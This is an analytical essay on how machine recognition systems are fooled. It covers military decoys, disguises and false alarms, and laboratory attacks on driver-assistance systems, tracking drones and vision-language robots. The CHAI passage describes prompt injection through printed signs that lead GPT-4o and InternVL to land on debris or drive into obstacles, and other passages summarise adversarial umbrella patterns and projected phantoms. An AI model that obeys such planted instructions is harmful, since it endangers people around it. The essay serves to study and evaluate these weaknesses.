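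If the burst did follow the afternoon alarm, harmless smoke led to two defensive responses. Sailors took the smoke for a sign of a missile and released chaff as a decoy, and a friendly ship's gun then fired on the chaff. The crews knew who had released it, but a gun in automatic mode fires without their input.

The technical cause is unclear. The Department of Defense says the gun "malfunctioned" but gives no details. The War Zone doesn't mention a malfunction. If there wasn't one, the gun's software mistook chaff, a cloud of metal strips, for a missile. Chaff soon slows to the speed of the wind, so a speed test should reject it, but a cartridge moves fast just after launch and might pass the test then.

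Automatic firing exists because a missile at 605 knots covers its last 1.5 kilometres in about five seconds. Requiring a person to approve each burst would have protected *Missouri* in this case, at the risk of letting a real missile through. A person can also approve a mistaken shot. Two days later, two US Bradley armoured vehicles stopped to direct surrendering Iraqi soldiers, came under fire from other Iraqis and shot back. American tank crews nearby thought the shots were aimed at them. They asked for authorisation to fire, received it, and destroyed both vehicles, killing one soldier. Investigators later concluded that the Bradleys had strayed about a kilometre into the other brigade's sector, where the crews had less reason to expect friendly vehicles. Whoever authorised the firing probably relied on the crews' own report, so the authorisation was hardly an independent check.

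Newer equipment has not removed this problem. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American fighter jets returning to their aircraft carrier and shot one down. The Washington Times (2025) reports that an investigation found "multiple data points" available on the ship that should have identified the jets as friendly. The investigation also found that the captain had a poor understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him correct it.

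### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed the spread of driverless taxis began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars. The cars stopped with their hazard lights on and did not move until somebody removed the cone.

The software may have recognised the cone correctly but misinterpreted the situation. A cone on the road usually closes a lane or marks a hazard, so a car designed to be cautious stops for it. A cone on the bonnet does neither, and it stays the same distance ahead however the car moves, unlike a cone on the road. A passer-by who had seen an activist put it there would have understood the situation at once.

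But the activists' videos only show cars standing still, which could have other explanations. The software may have registered an obstacle touching the car without identifying it, or it may have detected a blocked sensor and stopped the car as a precaution. Swapping the cone for other objects would help to distinguish these explanations. If only a cone stops the car, then how the software classifies the object matters, but it probably doesn't if a cardboard box of the same size works as well. If a towel over the sensor is enough, the car may be stopping because its view is obstructed.

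Stopping may have been the right response in any of these cases. A human driver would have got out and removed the cone, which a driverless car can't do. Even a car that recognised the prank would have had to wait for help or drive off with a loose object on its bonnet. With better perception, the car could have alerted the operator to the problem sooner, but someone would still have had to remove the cone.

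### Braking for nothing

Automatic emergency braking poses the same threshold problem at higher speed. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking, often on motorways with nothing in the way. Drivers commonly call this *phantom braking*. An unnecessary stop can cause a rear-end collision, so designers can't set the threshold as low as they might for a warning light. Shadows and bridges may trigger phantom braking, and people can also cause it on purpose, for example by projecting an image onto the road.

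The complaints amount to about one for every 1,200 cars but, as with the Waymo incidents, an error rate can't be calculated from them. Many drivers never complain, and some complain about braking that was justified. Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a large fleet. If 400,000 cars each drove 15,000 kilometres a year and braked for no reason once every million kilometres, there would be 6,000 false alarms a year.

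A 2024 US rule for automatic braking requires two tests for false alarms, one in which the car drives over a steel plate and one in which it drives between two parked cars. Passing shows that a car can handle those two scenes, but thousands of kilometres of ordinary road may contain other scenes that cause false alarms.

Designers can reduce the harm from an early mistake by making the response gradual. A car can warn the driver on weak evidence, brake lightly as the evidence improves, and brake hard only when the evidence is strong or time has nearly run out. Waiting for better evidence still uses up stopping distance, as it did in Tempe.

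### Are sensitive alarms worth it?

In its statement on the lawsuit, Omnilert argues that "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", so the software should send reviewers anything that could be one. This is reasonable as long as the only response to an alert is that someone looks at it. At two minutes each, 12 false alerts a day would take one reviewer 24 minutes, and a school system would have to put very little value on an early warning of a shooting to consider that too much time. The update from Baltimore County Public Schools also quotes a county councilman who says officials showed him cases in which Omnilert helped to prevent bad outcomes, though it gives no details.

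Sending armed police to a harmless alarm can get an innocent person killed. Suppose the chance of a death is 1 in 10,000 for each such response, and that a prompt response to a real gun saves half a life on average. In the ten-year example, sending police to all 36,500 raw alarms would kill between three and four people on average and save half a life. If a reviewer lets through only 36.5 harmless alarms, the expected deaths fall to 0.004 and the lives saved barely change. These numbers are invented and leave out the fear and humiliation of people like the Kenwood students, who still have nightmares, according to their lawyer. Still, they show why a sensitive detector needs a review step that reliably stops police from being sent to harmless alarms.

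Human review can become less reliable over time. When more than 99% of alerts need no action, a reviewer who cancels every alert without looking will almost always be right, and nobody will notice the habit until a real gun appears. One remedy is to mix in test pictures of guns occasionally and record how many the reviewers catch. Another is to raise the alarm's threshold, but that makes the system more likely to miss a real gun.

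Supporters also claim that detectors deter people from bringing weapons. Alison Perkins-Cohen, chief of staff of Baltimore City's schools, told the committee that Evolv's scanners seemed to have this effect because they were finding few weapons. But the scanners would also find few weapons if pupils had brought few before, or if the scanners missed them. A comparison of weapons found by other means, before and after installation and in schools without scanners, would be better evidence.

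Making a camera-based gun detector more sensitive may lead it to flag more harmless objects, such as crisp packets, but won't help it find a gun that its cameras can't see. In January 2025, Omnilert's system did not detect a gun, which CBS News describes as hidden, before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville.

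## Do decoys and disguises work against machine recognition in the field?

Decoys and disguises stay in full view and change what the sensor measures, unlike the hidden gun in Nashville. Most reports of their use against machines come from the war in Ukraine, where both sides fly a great many drones and have good reason to mislead the enemy's drones.

### What a decoy has to reproduce

A recogniser works from a limited set of measurements, so two objects that produce the same measurements get the same label, however different they are otherwise. A decoy therefore has to match the real thing only in the features the recogniser uses, in its sensor's waveband and at its viewing distance. A cloud of naval chaff looks nothing like a ship to the eye, but its echo can pass for a ship's on a missile's radar. An aircraft painted on concrete may pass for a real one in a photograph taken from directly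 overhead, but lidar would show that it is flat.

A decoy needs less detail the farther away the camera is. Suppose a drone's camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. From 3 kilometres away, each pixel covers about 1.6 metres, so a 10-metre missile launcher is six pixels long and a generator beside it is about one pixel. From 300 metres, each pixel covers 16 centimetres, and a viewer might notice that the generator is the wrong model. A zoom lens has much the same effect as moving closer.

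A decoy has to match every feature the recogniser checks, whereas a disguise only has to change enough of them to bring the recogniser's score for the object below the detection threshold. But the disguise must keep the score that low for as long as the object is in view, because a few clear frames may be enough for the recogniser to identify it.

A person who sees a missile launcher in a field can ask why it is there, why nobody is guarding it and whether it was there yesterday. A decoy needs to look real and be in a believable situation to deceive a careful person.

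### Eight Marines and a robot

A much-repeated story about disguises comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst. It concerns Squad X, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to give infantry squads robots and sensors that watch their surroundings. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines walked around in front of a robot for six days to train it to detect people. On the seventh day, they tried to reach and touch the robot without being detected. Business Insider adds that they had placed it in the centre of a traffic circle.

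All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two others hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he approached. Phil Root, who ran Squad X, told Scharre that you could hear the pair under the box giggling the whole time.

Scharre attributes the result to distribution shift, since the system had learned what people look like when they walk and these Marines did not look like that. Root pointed out that a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, whereas a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. A human sentry might not have recognised a Marine under the box, but would have known that cardboard boxes and fir trees don't normally cross a road by themselves.

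This is a single anecdote about an early system, told by the man who ran the programme. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field tests with Marines in California but does not mention this trial. The story also includes no baseline for how many Marines the robot would have detected if they had walked up to it undisguised. A detector that caught each person 30% of the time would miss eight in a row about 6% of the time, or 12% if each pair counts as one attempt. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

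### Decoy drones

The war in Ukraine has produced many more cases, but almost none with measurements.

| Measure | Aims to deceive | Who or what it has deceived | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drones that resemble armed ones on radar | Radar and the crews who rely on it | Both, in that neither can tell the drones apart | Good: Russian and Ukrainian sources agree |
| Wooden and inflatable equipment | Mainly analysts watching drone video | People | Fair: a credible account, but no reliable count |
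| Tyres on aircraft | Missiles and drones that recognise images | Some vision models, according to a US official | Weak: no published test, and drones still hit covered aircraft |
| Aircraft painted on airfields | Drones with simple cameras | Nothing reported | Expert opinion about the purpose only |
| Striped trucks | Drones with AI targeting | Nothing reported | Conflicting opinions, no results |

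Associated Press' *Operation False Target*, an investigation from November 2024, explains why the unarmed drones work. A person familiar with Russian drone production told its reporters that the plan dated from late 2022 and that, by the time they spoke, one factory was making about 40 decoys and 10 armed drones a day. He and Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronics expert, estimated that decoys made up more than half of the drones launched at Ukraine.

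Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for the Ukrainian Air Force, described each drone as "just a point on the radar" with a speed, a direction and an altitude. The decoys match armed drones on all three. A gunner who had shot down about a dozen drones said he couldn't tell them apart in the sky either, because the difference is inside the drone. Situational context doesn't help much, since decoys fly in the same swarm and towards the same city as the armed drones.

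The crews know that many of their targets are harmless. They shoot anyway, and the alarm rule from the previous section suggests that they are right to. If only one drone in five is armed and every shot works, shooting at all of them is worthwhile as long as an armed drone does, on average, more than five times as much harm as a shot costs. These decoys therefore draw fire even when the crews have no false beliefs about the swarm as a whole. Some decoys also carry a camera that reveals where the air defences are, so even an unarmed drone can do harm if the crews let it pass.

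None of this shows a trained classifier making a mistake. Even a perfect classifier can't tell two drones apart if it receives only their speed, direction and altitude, and all three match.

### Wooden launchers

Two US Army air-defence officers, Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, describe for the Modern War Institute at West Point how Ukrainian units protect their Patriot missile batteries with dummies. They begin with a strike in which Russian analysts watching video from a surveillance drone pick out a launcher, a generator and the radar, and attack drones destroy the radar. Russian state media celebrate, but military bloggers then study the video and notice a non-standard generator, interceptors that seem to be wooden, and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck to the wreck.

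The driver's calm was a contextual clue that the analysts missed or noticed too late. The dummies need only what the two officers call medium fidelity, because jamming and air defences force both armies to rely on cheap surveillance drones that send low-resolution video from high up. A dummy that the enemy eventually recognises still worked if the real battery fired or moved in the meantime.

Ukrainian crews also supply the context that a human analyst would look for by staying near the dummies, moving them about and tending to them after strikes. Military planners call such routine activity a *pattern of life*. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, argued that decoys now need it to fool machines too. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes him as saying that an adversary with advanced algorithms would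 immediately discount a plain inflatable F-35. He gave no example, but if he is right, some military software already uses more than an object's appearance to identify it.

Alexander and Burlison support their case with Russian claims. By May 2025 Russian officials had claimed the destruction of at least five Patriot systems, and later as many as five more. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October 2025 and was still using Patriots. Dummies are a likely reason for the mismatch, but the officials may also have exaggerated, or counted a single launcher or radar as a whole system.

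### Tyres and painted bombers

In August 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid over their wings. At the end of their flight, some cruise missiles find their target by comparing infrared camera images with stored ones. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tyres might break up an aircraft's infrared signature and make it harder for such missiles to recognise, but noted that nobody knew how well this worked.

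A year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when tyres cover the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone took this as confirmation that this was Russia's purpose. But Moore was giving an example in a discussion of AI and data, and she cited no test or weapon that the tyres had defeated. Her claim is plausible, since the small classifier shown mugs with crocodile skin performed badly on unfamiliar surfaces, but it doesn't establish that any missile missed.

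Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2 and of a submarine at a naval base. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, the airpower analyst Justin Bronk judges that the painted aircraft were probably meant to draw attack drones with simple cameras away from real aircraft. This is his opinion of their purpose, and no report describes a drone hitting a painting. People who examined the satellite images recognised the outlines as paint.

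Drones have hit aircraft with tyres on them, but this doesn't prove that they recognised the aircraft, since they may have flown to the coordinates of a parking place. Oleniak, in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*, passes on the opposite conclusion from the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. It argues that Ukrainian drones must be able to recognise covered aircraft because they hit some of the Tu-22M3 bombers at the Olenya base, all of which had tyres on them.

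Operation Spiderweb is better documented. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's Security Service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into the country on trucks. The service's *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia's rear* claims hits on 41 aircraft. An independent analysis, Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), found damaged and destroyed aircraft at four bases but does not settle the total. The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (2025) reports that the attacked aircraft had tyres on their wings.

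It is unclear whether people or software recognised those aircraft. Pilots steer first-person-view drones like these by watching live video, and a pilot would not mistake a bomber with tyres for something else. But according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*, the Security Service said that drones which lost their connection continued using pre-programmed routes and AI algorithms. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that the AI had trained on old Russian aircraft in museums so that drones could hit the weak spots. The raid shows that the tyres failed against this software only if it guided some of the final approaches.

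Hits alone can't measure the effect of the tyres. That would require comparing how often the same weapon misses covered and uncovered aircraft.

### Zebra trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian military trucks painted with bold white stripes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, counted at least two patterns, one of fairly straight lines and one of leaf-like swirls, which extended even over the wheels. The British navy painted ships in a similar way during the First World War so that submarine crews would misjudge their speed and course. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* reports that Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with a US-made drone called the Hornet. An operator reportedly selects a target, which the AI may have flagged, and the drone makes the final attack by itself.

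Experts disagree about whether the stripes help. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that they make a truck look unlike the images the classifier was trained on. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy expected some effect on any detector that hadn't seen the patterns. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian blogger who thought an effect on modern algorithms unlikely, and Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian group Project Ploughshares, who points out that thermal cameras detect an engine's heat whatever the paint looks like. The land-warfare researcher Nick Reynolds says in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) that the effect depends largely on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the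 paint itself reduces the heat signature.

A Ukrainian drone commander, Mykola Kolesnyk, said on television that the stripes painted on Russian trucks would not hinder his unit at all. United24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) gives no figures to support this, and a commander has reason to discourage the enemy. The other accounts don't compare how often drones hit striped and plain trucks either.

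The stripes don't fool people, and they make a truck more conspicuous to anyone watching the video. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology agency, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026) says that human operators still fly most combat drones and that markings would hardly deceive them.

The disguise can still work when a human must authorise each strike, because the operator may see only what the software flags. Suppose the software flags 80% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and the operator approves every truck it flags. The stripes then halve the number of strikes without deceiving the operator. If the operator searches the video directly, the same stripes make the truck easier to find. Newdick thinks the paint is probably meant for the search stage, and Infobae expects software to take over more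 of the work as drone numbers grow. Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones in 2026.

### How long does a disguise last?

Engineers can retrain a recogniser once they have pictures of the new disguise. Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images of striped vehicles, after which Russia could change the pattern and force engineers to retrain again. The swirls may already have been such a change. Moore similarly argued about tyres that if a new model takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day, the effort achieves very little.

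The outcome depends on whether new patterns appear faster than recognisers can be retrained. If a new pattern appears every 60 days, a recogniser that takes 180 days to retrain is always out of date, while one that takes six days is out of date only a tenth of the time. This assumes that a recogniser must learn each pattern from scratch, but one that has seen many patterns may rely less on paint. Newdick notes that simulated images can speed up training but says it is unclear how hard it would be to keep up with endless new patterns. Brave1 told Infobae's source that Ukraine was adapting faster than Russia but gave no figures.

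Collecting the images is harder for disguises than for decoys. When the software misses a disguised truck, it produces no alert, so somebody has to find the truck in the video. A strike often reveals that a decoy is fake, as happened with the wooden Patriots.

Retraining can also create false positives. Newdick suggests teaching drones to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. De Cubber cautions more generally that a detector trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Civilian and military vehicles share the roads where these drones search for targets, so such an error could kill civilians.

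Retraining cannot help a radar distinguish armed from unarmed drones if it measures the same values for both. But when a decoy differs measurably from what it imitates, its advantage is probably temporary. In an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, even the founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, expects a false signature to work best on first exposure, until the enemy trains its systems on confirmed examples. The founder thinks this period is likely to be short.

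The article begins with a deception that worked on people. In January 2025, near Pokrovsk, the author made a fake radio call for help from a trench that Ukrainian forces were due to occupy. Russian soldiers were listening, and two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two of them coming out to check it, along with an apparent prisoner. The author argues that decoys should now target automated classification too, but calls this "my proposal, not an observed result" and adds that outsiders can't observe the outputs of enemy classifiers. Someone who sells decoys would gain from claiming more, which makes the admission more credible.

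### What a decoy costs the attacker and the defender

Some decoys are useful mainly because the enemy spends more shooting them down than they cost. According to War on the Rocks, a Russian decoy drone costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At $500,000 per interceptor, the defender spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone, which lets the defender spend less than the attacker when a decoy costs close to $10,000.

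Prices are less favourable to decoys on the ground. High-end inflatable vehicles cost $10,000 to $100,000. That is less than the $216,717 the US Department of Defense paid for a Javelin anti-tank missile in 2021, but far more than a basic first-person-view attack drone, which costs about $400. The cheapest of these inflatables would have to absorb 25 such drones to recover its price in munitions alone.

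Its main value is in protecting the real vehicle. If *q* is the chance that a decoy draws an attack, *w* the cost of the weapon, *h* the chance that this weapon would otherwise have destroyed the real vehicle, *V* the value of that vehicle and *c* the cost of the decoy, the average gain is

*q*(*w* + *hV*) − *c*,

assuming that the decoy is a total loss every time. Take a $10,000 inflatable, a $400 drone and, as invented figures, a $1 million vehicle that the drone would have had a 5% chance of destroying. The inflatable then pays for itself if it draws an attack about 20% of the time. The prices in this calculation are roughly known, but *q* depends on how well the decoy deceives whoever or whatever is looking, and neither army publishes that number.

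## What have experiments with false objects, patterns and signs shown?

Researchers publish how often their decoys work, which armies rarely do. They have tested projected images, printed patterns and written signs against driver-assistance systems, drones and small robots. Each experiment exploits the machine's lack of some piece of information, such as whether an object is solid, where road signs belong, how far away a person is or who wrote a message.

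### A pedestrian made of light

A photograph of a person and a real person can produce nearly the same pixels, because a single camera image doesn't record depth. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested whether commercial driver-assistance systems can tell the two apart. Their false objects, which they called *phantoms*, were flat images projected or shown on a screen. In one test, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X travelling at 18 mph under cruise control. The car's display showed a pedestrian, and the car braked to 14 mph.

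The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid body where the picture was. Nassi and colleagues concluded that such systems rely on the camera so as not to miss a real pedestrian. This fits the alarm rule. People reflect radar weakly, so if the radar could cancel a camera detection, the car would sometimes hit someone, which is much worse than slowing by 4 mph for a picture.

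That test was a demonstration with one car, so it gives no success rate. The researchers did measure rates for seven research models that detect road signs. Without the countermeasure described in a later section, these models accepted between 81% and nearly 100% of projected signs.

Face recognition has a similar weakness. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on false faces that seem to float in space, draws a parallel with Nassi and colleagues' work and warns that sharper sensors can make a system easier to deceive. A sharper camera captures a good fake in more detail, including its flaws, but the flaws help only if the software looks for them.

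### Signs in the wrong place

Measuring depth is less useful against a false road sign, because real signs are flat too. The main clue is where the sign is. Nassi and colleagues ran a test on a closed campus road, using a television screen as a digital billboard. They report on their project page that a stop sign inserted into a hamburger advertisement for a fraction of a second made Tesla's Autopilot stop the car in the middle of the road. A driver who noticed the sign would probably have dismissed it, since a stop sign in an advertisement doesn't apply to traffic.

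Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022), in *bAdvertisement*, did something similar with a printed advertisement. They first projected signs in front of a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. It accepted signs in colours that real traffic signs never have, and signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers then fixed a lottery advertisement to the back of a car and followed it around a closed car park. The device read one of the winning numbers as a speed limit of 30 km/h and another as 50 km/h.

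They had changed the first number slightly, but the second was already in the original advertisement, so the lottery company had probably printed a decoy by accident. The same paper mentions a Tesla that mistook a Burger King sign for a stop sign and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

Nassi and colleagues conclude that the device ignores colour and context. Their tests show only that it still accepted a clear sign when the colour was wrong or the location was odd. A device that gave context a little weight could have behaved the same way, because strong evidence from appearance can outweigh prior expectations. The researchers also report no success rates.

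### A picture that looks solid from one spot

Street artists sometimes paint pictures that look three-dimensional from one viewpoint but stretched from most others. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025), which is unrelated to the earlier phantoms, used this technique to make detectors register a car on an empty road. All its results come from simulators.

A frame counted as a success if the detector confidently reported an object that wasn't there. The success rate against Faster R-CNN, the most susceptible of the four detectors, first reached its peak of 100% when the simulated car was about 8 metres away. The paper's headline figure of over 90% applies to favourable conditions at close range. Averaged over distances from 3 to 9 metres, the success rate was 71% for Faster R-CNN, a little over 50% for YOLOv5 and SSD, and 27% for RetinaNet. Simulated rain lowered the Faster R-CNN average to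 56%.

Shuvo and Hossain argue that the short range makes the illusion more dangerous, because the car has no time for a safe manoeuvre and brakes hard, which could cause a rear-end collision. But the short range also limits the effect. A car at 40 mph covers 8 metres in less than half a second, so even braking at 7 metres per second squared the whole way would slow it by only about 8 mph before it reached the picture. It would lose more speed only if the software kept braking after the illusion had gone.

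The software could have rejected the false car by checking earlier images. A second before, the camera saw a distorted shape lying flat on the road, whereas a real car would have been visible from much farther away. But software can't dismiss everything that appears suddenly at close range, because a real person can appear that way too, as the child in Santa Monica did.

In a second simulation, each deceived car also broadcast emergency warnings to other vehicles by radio. The extra messages slowed the network, and the worst-case age of its safety information rose from 170 to 287 milliseconds with 60 vehicles and to 321 with 120. At 40 mph, a car travels less than 3 metres in the added time. This result depends on the other vehicles trusting the warnings.

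### A drone that judges distance by size

Some camera drones can follow a person automatically. A common method is to draw a box around the person and keep the box the same size in the image. If *S* is the person's true height, *D* the distance and *f* a constant of the camera, the height of the person in the image is

*h* = *f* *S* / *D*.

When the person walks away, *h* shrinks and the drone flies closer until *h* is back to its starting value. The same thing happens if the person stands still and the tracker's box shrinks by mistake. Suppose the drone starts at a distance *D*₀ and the box then covers only a fraction *r* of the person's height. The drone moves until *f* *r* *S* / *D* equals *f* *S* / *D*₀, which gives

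*D* = *r* *D*₀.

If the tracker reports half the true height, a drone that started 12 metres away ends up 6 metres away. A separate distance measurement would reveal the mistake, and the rest of the picture might too, because the ground and trees around the person look larger as the drone approaches.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used umbrellas with adversarial patterns against drones that track people. The person being followed opens the umbrella towards the drone, and the tracker locks on to a small part of the pattern. The researchers flew three commercial drones ten times each.

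| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 metres | Within 6 metres | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 8 of 10 |

A net gun has a range of 9 metres, and Xie and colleagues used one to catch the Mini 4 Pro in a demonstration. Some attacks on a drone's sensors become possible at 6 metres. The threshold for a crash was half a metre, close enough for the person to hit the drone with the umbrella. The researchers suspect that the two lighter drones lack checks that the Mini 4 Pro makes on its own tracking.

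Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%. These results also include no flights with a plain umbrella for comparison. However, a recording of the Mini 4 Pro's controller screen supports the explanation, because it shows the tracking box shrinking onto part of the pattern as the drone flies in.

The paper also reports success rates of 100%, but these come from an easier test. The researchers knew exactly which tracker they were attacking, and someone carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand until the box was back to its original size. Starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some of the trials that counted as pulling the drone within 9 metres started within that distance.

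The paper also measures how well a pattern made for one research tracker works on others. The best pattern scored an average of 18.2%. Across all the patterns, the average was 13.1% for a simpler type and 4.0% for a type designed to keep pulling the drone closer. Xie and colleagues calculated these scores by checking video frames against a range of thresholds, some of them very strict, rather than by counting successful flights. A pattern that always shrank the box to half the umbrella's area would score only about 50%. An average of 18.2% on research trackers is therefore compatible with success in 60% or 80% of flights on a particular drone.

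Transfer was still poor, since only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern, the one that scored 18.2%, happens to resemble a standing person.

The researchers also asked 200 people in the United States whether the umbrellas would attract attention. About 79% said an umbrella on a dry day would not seem abnormal, and 5.9% picked out the attack pattern as suspicious. The attack is probably more conspicuous than these results suggest, because participants judged the umbrella and its pattern but didn't see anyone hide behind it and point it at a drone.

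People could use such an umbrella against a police drone or a stalker's drone. Xie and colleagues told the manufacturers about the weakness before publishing.

### Instructions from a stranger

A robot controlled by a vision-language model can read, which is useful at roadworks, where a worker may hold up a sign that nobody programmed the robot to expect. But strangers can also use text to communicate with the robot. Computer scientists use the term *prompt injection* for hiding an instruction in material that a language model is meant only to process. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) did this in *CHAI* with signs placed in the robot's view.

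The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, which anyone can download. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use scenes that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Task | Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a safe roof for a drone to land on | Simulation | 0.0 | 71.4 | 21.9 | 52.2 |
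| Choose what a car should do | Street photographs, sign added digitally | 2.1 | 81.9 | 33.1 | 51.3 |
| Find a particular police car from a drone | Simulation | 0.0 | 91.0 | 15.0 | 66.5 |
| Stop a small robot car, sign on the obstacle | Real camera, printed sign | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Stop a small robot car, sign beside the obstacle | Real camera, printed sign | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

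In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the pictures even without a sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

In a separate simulation of a whole landing, the drone always chose the roof clear of debris when there was no sign. When a sign on the debris-covered roof labeled it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. Every run used the same route, so the results are weak evidence of how the drone would behave on other approaches or in other cities.

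The researchers used a real robot car, but they scored the model's commands for photographs from its camera. The rates of 88% and 93% are therefore the shares of photographs that produced a command to drive on, not collision rates.

GPT-4o's written explanations help to show that, in these examples, the model had much of the context it needed but gave more weight to the sign. In the robot-car test, it recognised the obstacle and the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but chose to go ahead because the sign suggested that this was safe. In the landing simulation, it chose the roof with the sign partly because the empty roof had no sign marking it as safe.

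It had no information about who had put the sign there or why. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that building owners put up a "safe" sign on 10% of safe roofs, and that attackers put one on 1% of dangerous roofs. A sign then multiplies the odds that the roof is safe by ten. If attackers mark 10% of dangerous roofs, an identical sign provides no information about whether the roof is safe. These numbers are invented, but a robot needs estimates like these to decide how far to trust a sign.

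In the police-car test, the researchers added the police department's name to a civilian sports car, and the software identified it as the missing patrol car. The department's name is good evidence that a car is a patrol car as long as few people have reason to fake it.

GPT-4o, the more capable model, followed the signs more often than InternVL did. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

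### Do attackers need computed patterns?

The projected pedestrian, the lottery number and the name on the car are ordinary images and words. They fool the system because they contain features it was built to recognise, whereas adversarial patterns rely on peculiarities of the system that an attacker first has to find. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes this distinction for projected lane markings, which it says "exploit the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities".

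This difference already motivated *MobilBye* (2019), which argued that computed attacks on traffic signs were too complicated to be practical. It showed that a drone could deceive a commercial Mobileye system with a simpler attack.

In the umbrella experiments, Xie and colleagues also tested pictures of the people being followed, as a baseline for the computed patterns. On four research trackers, the pictures scored 36.0% on average, compared with 53.6% for the patterns designed to keep pulling the drone closer. When both the person and the place were new, the pictures scored 12.6% and the patterns 34.0%. Computing the pattern therefore helps when the attacker knows the tracker. On the commercial drones, whose trackers the researchers did not know, the only pattern that worked was the one that looked like a person.

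The signs in CHAI fall between the two types. They use ordinary words, but a computer searched for effective wording and colours. Some plain signs failed. In one example, the driving software correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign directing it to proceed, but it proceeded when the same word appeared in different colours. The benefit of optimising the colours depended on the task. With well-chosen words in plain lettering, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 87% of the police-car pictures, and optimising the colours raised this only to 92%. In the landing task, the same step raised the rate from 26% to 73%. Badly chosen words rarely worked in either task, whatever they looked like.

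Ordinary images should therefore carry over to unfamiliar systems more easily than computed ones, and they require less skill. They are also harder to counter by retraining, because a detector that learns to ignore a good picture of a pedestrian may ignore real pedestrians too. But bystanders are more likely to understand a readable false sign. Burbano and colleagues found examples in which the driving software also obeyed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which fewer people in an English-speaking city would understand.

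### From research models to products

The best evidence on whether laboratory results carry over to products comes from tests of patterns meant to hide traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks of this kind on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They had first reproduced the attacks on research models, with success rates close to or above those originally reported, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

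On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the other two combinations worked every time, and for at least one of them the original paper had reported a transfer rate below 20%. A laboratory rate can therefore overstate or understate how well an attack works on a particular car.

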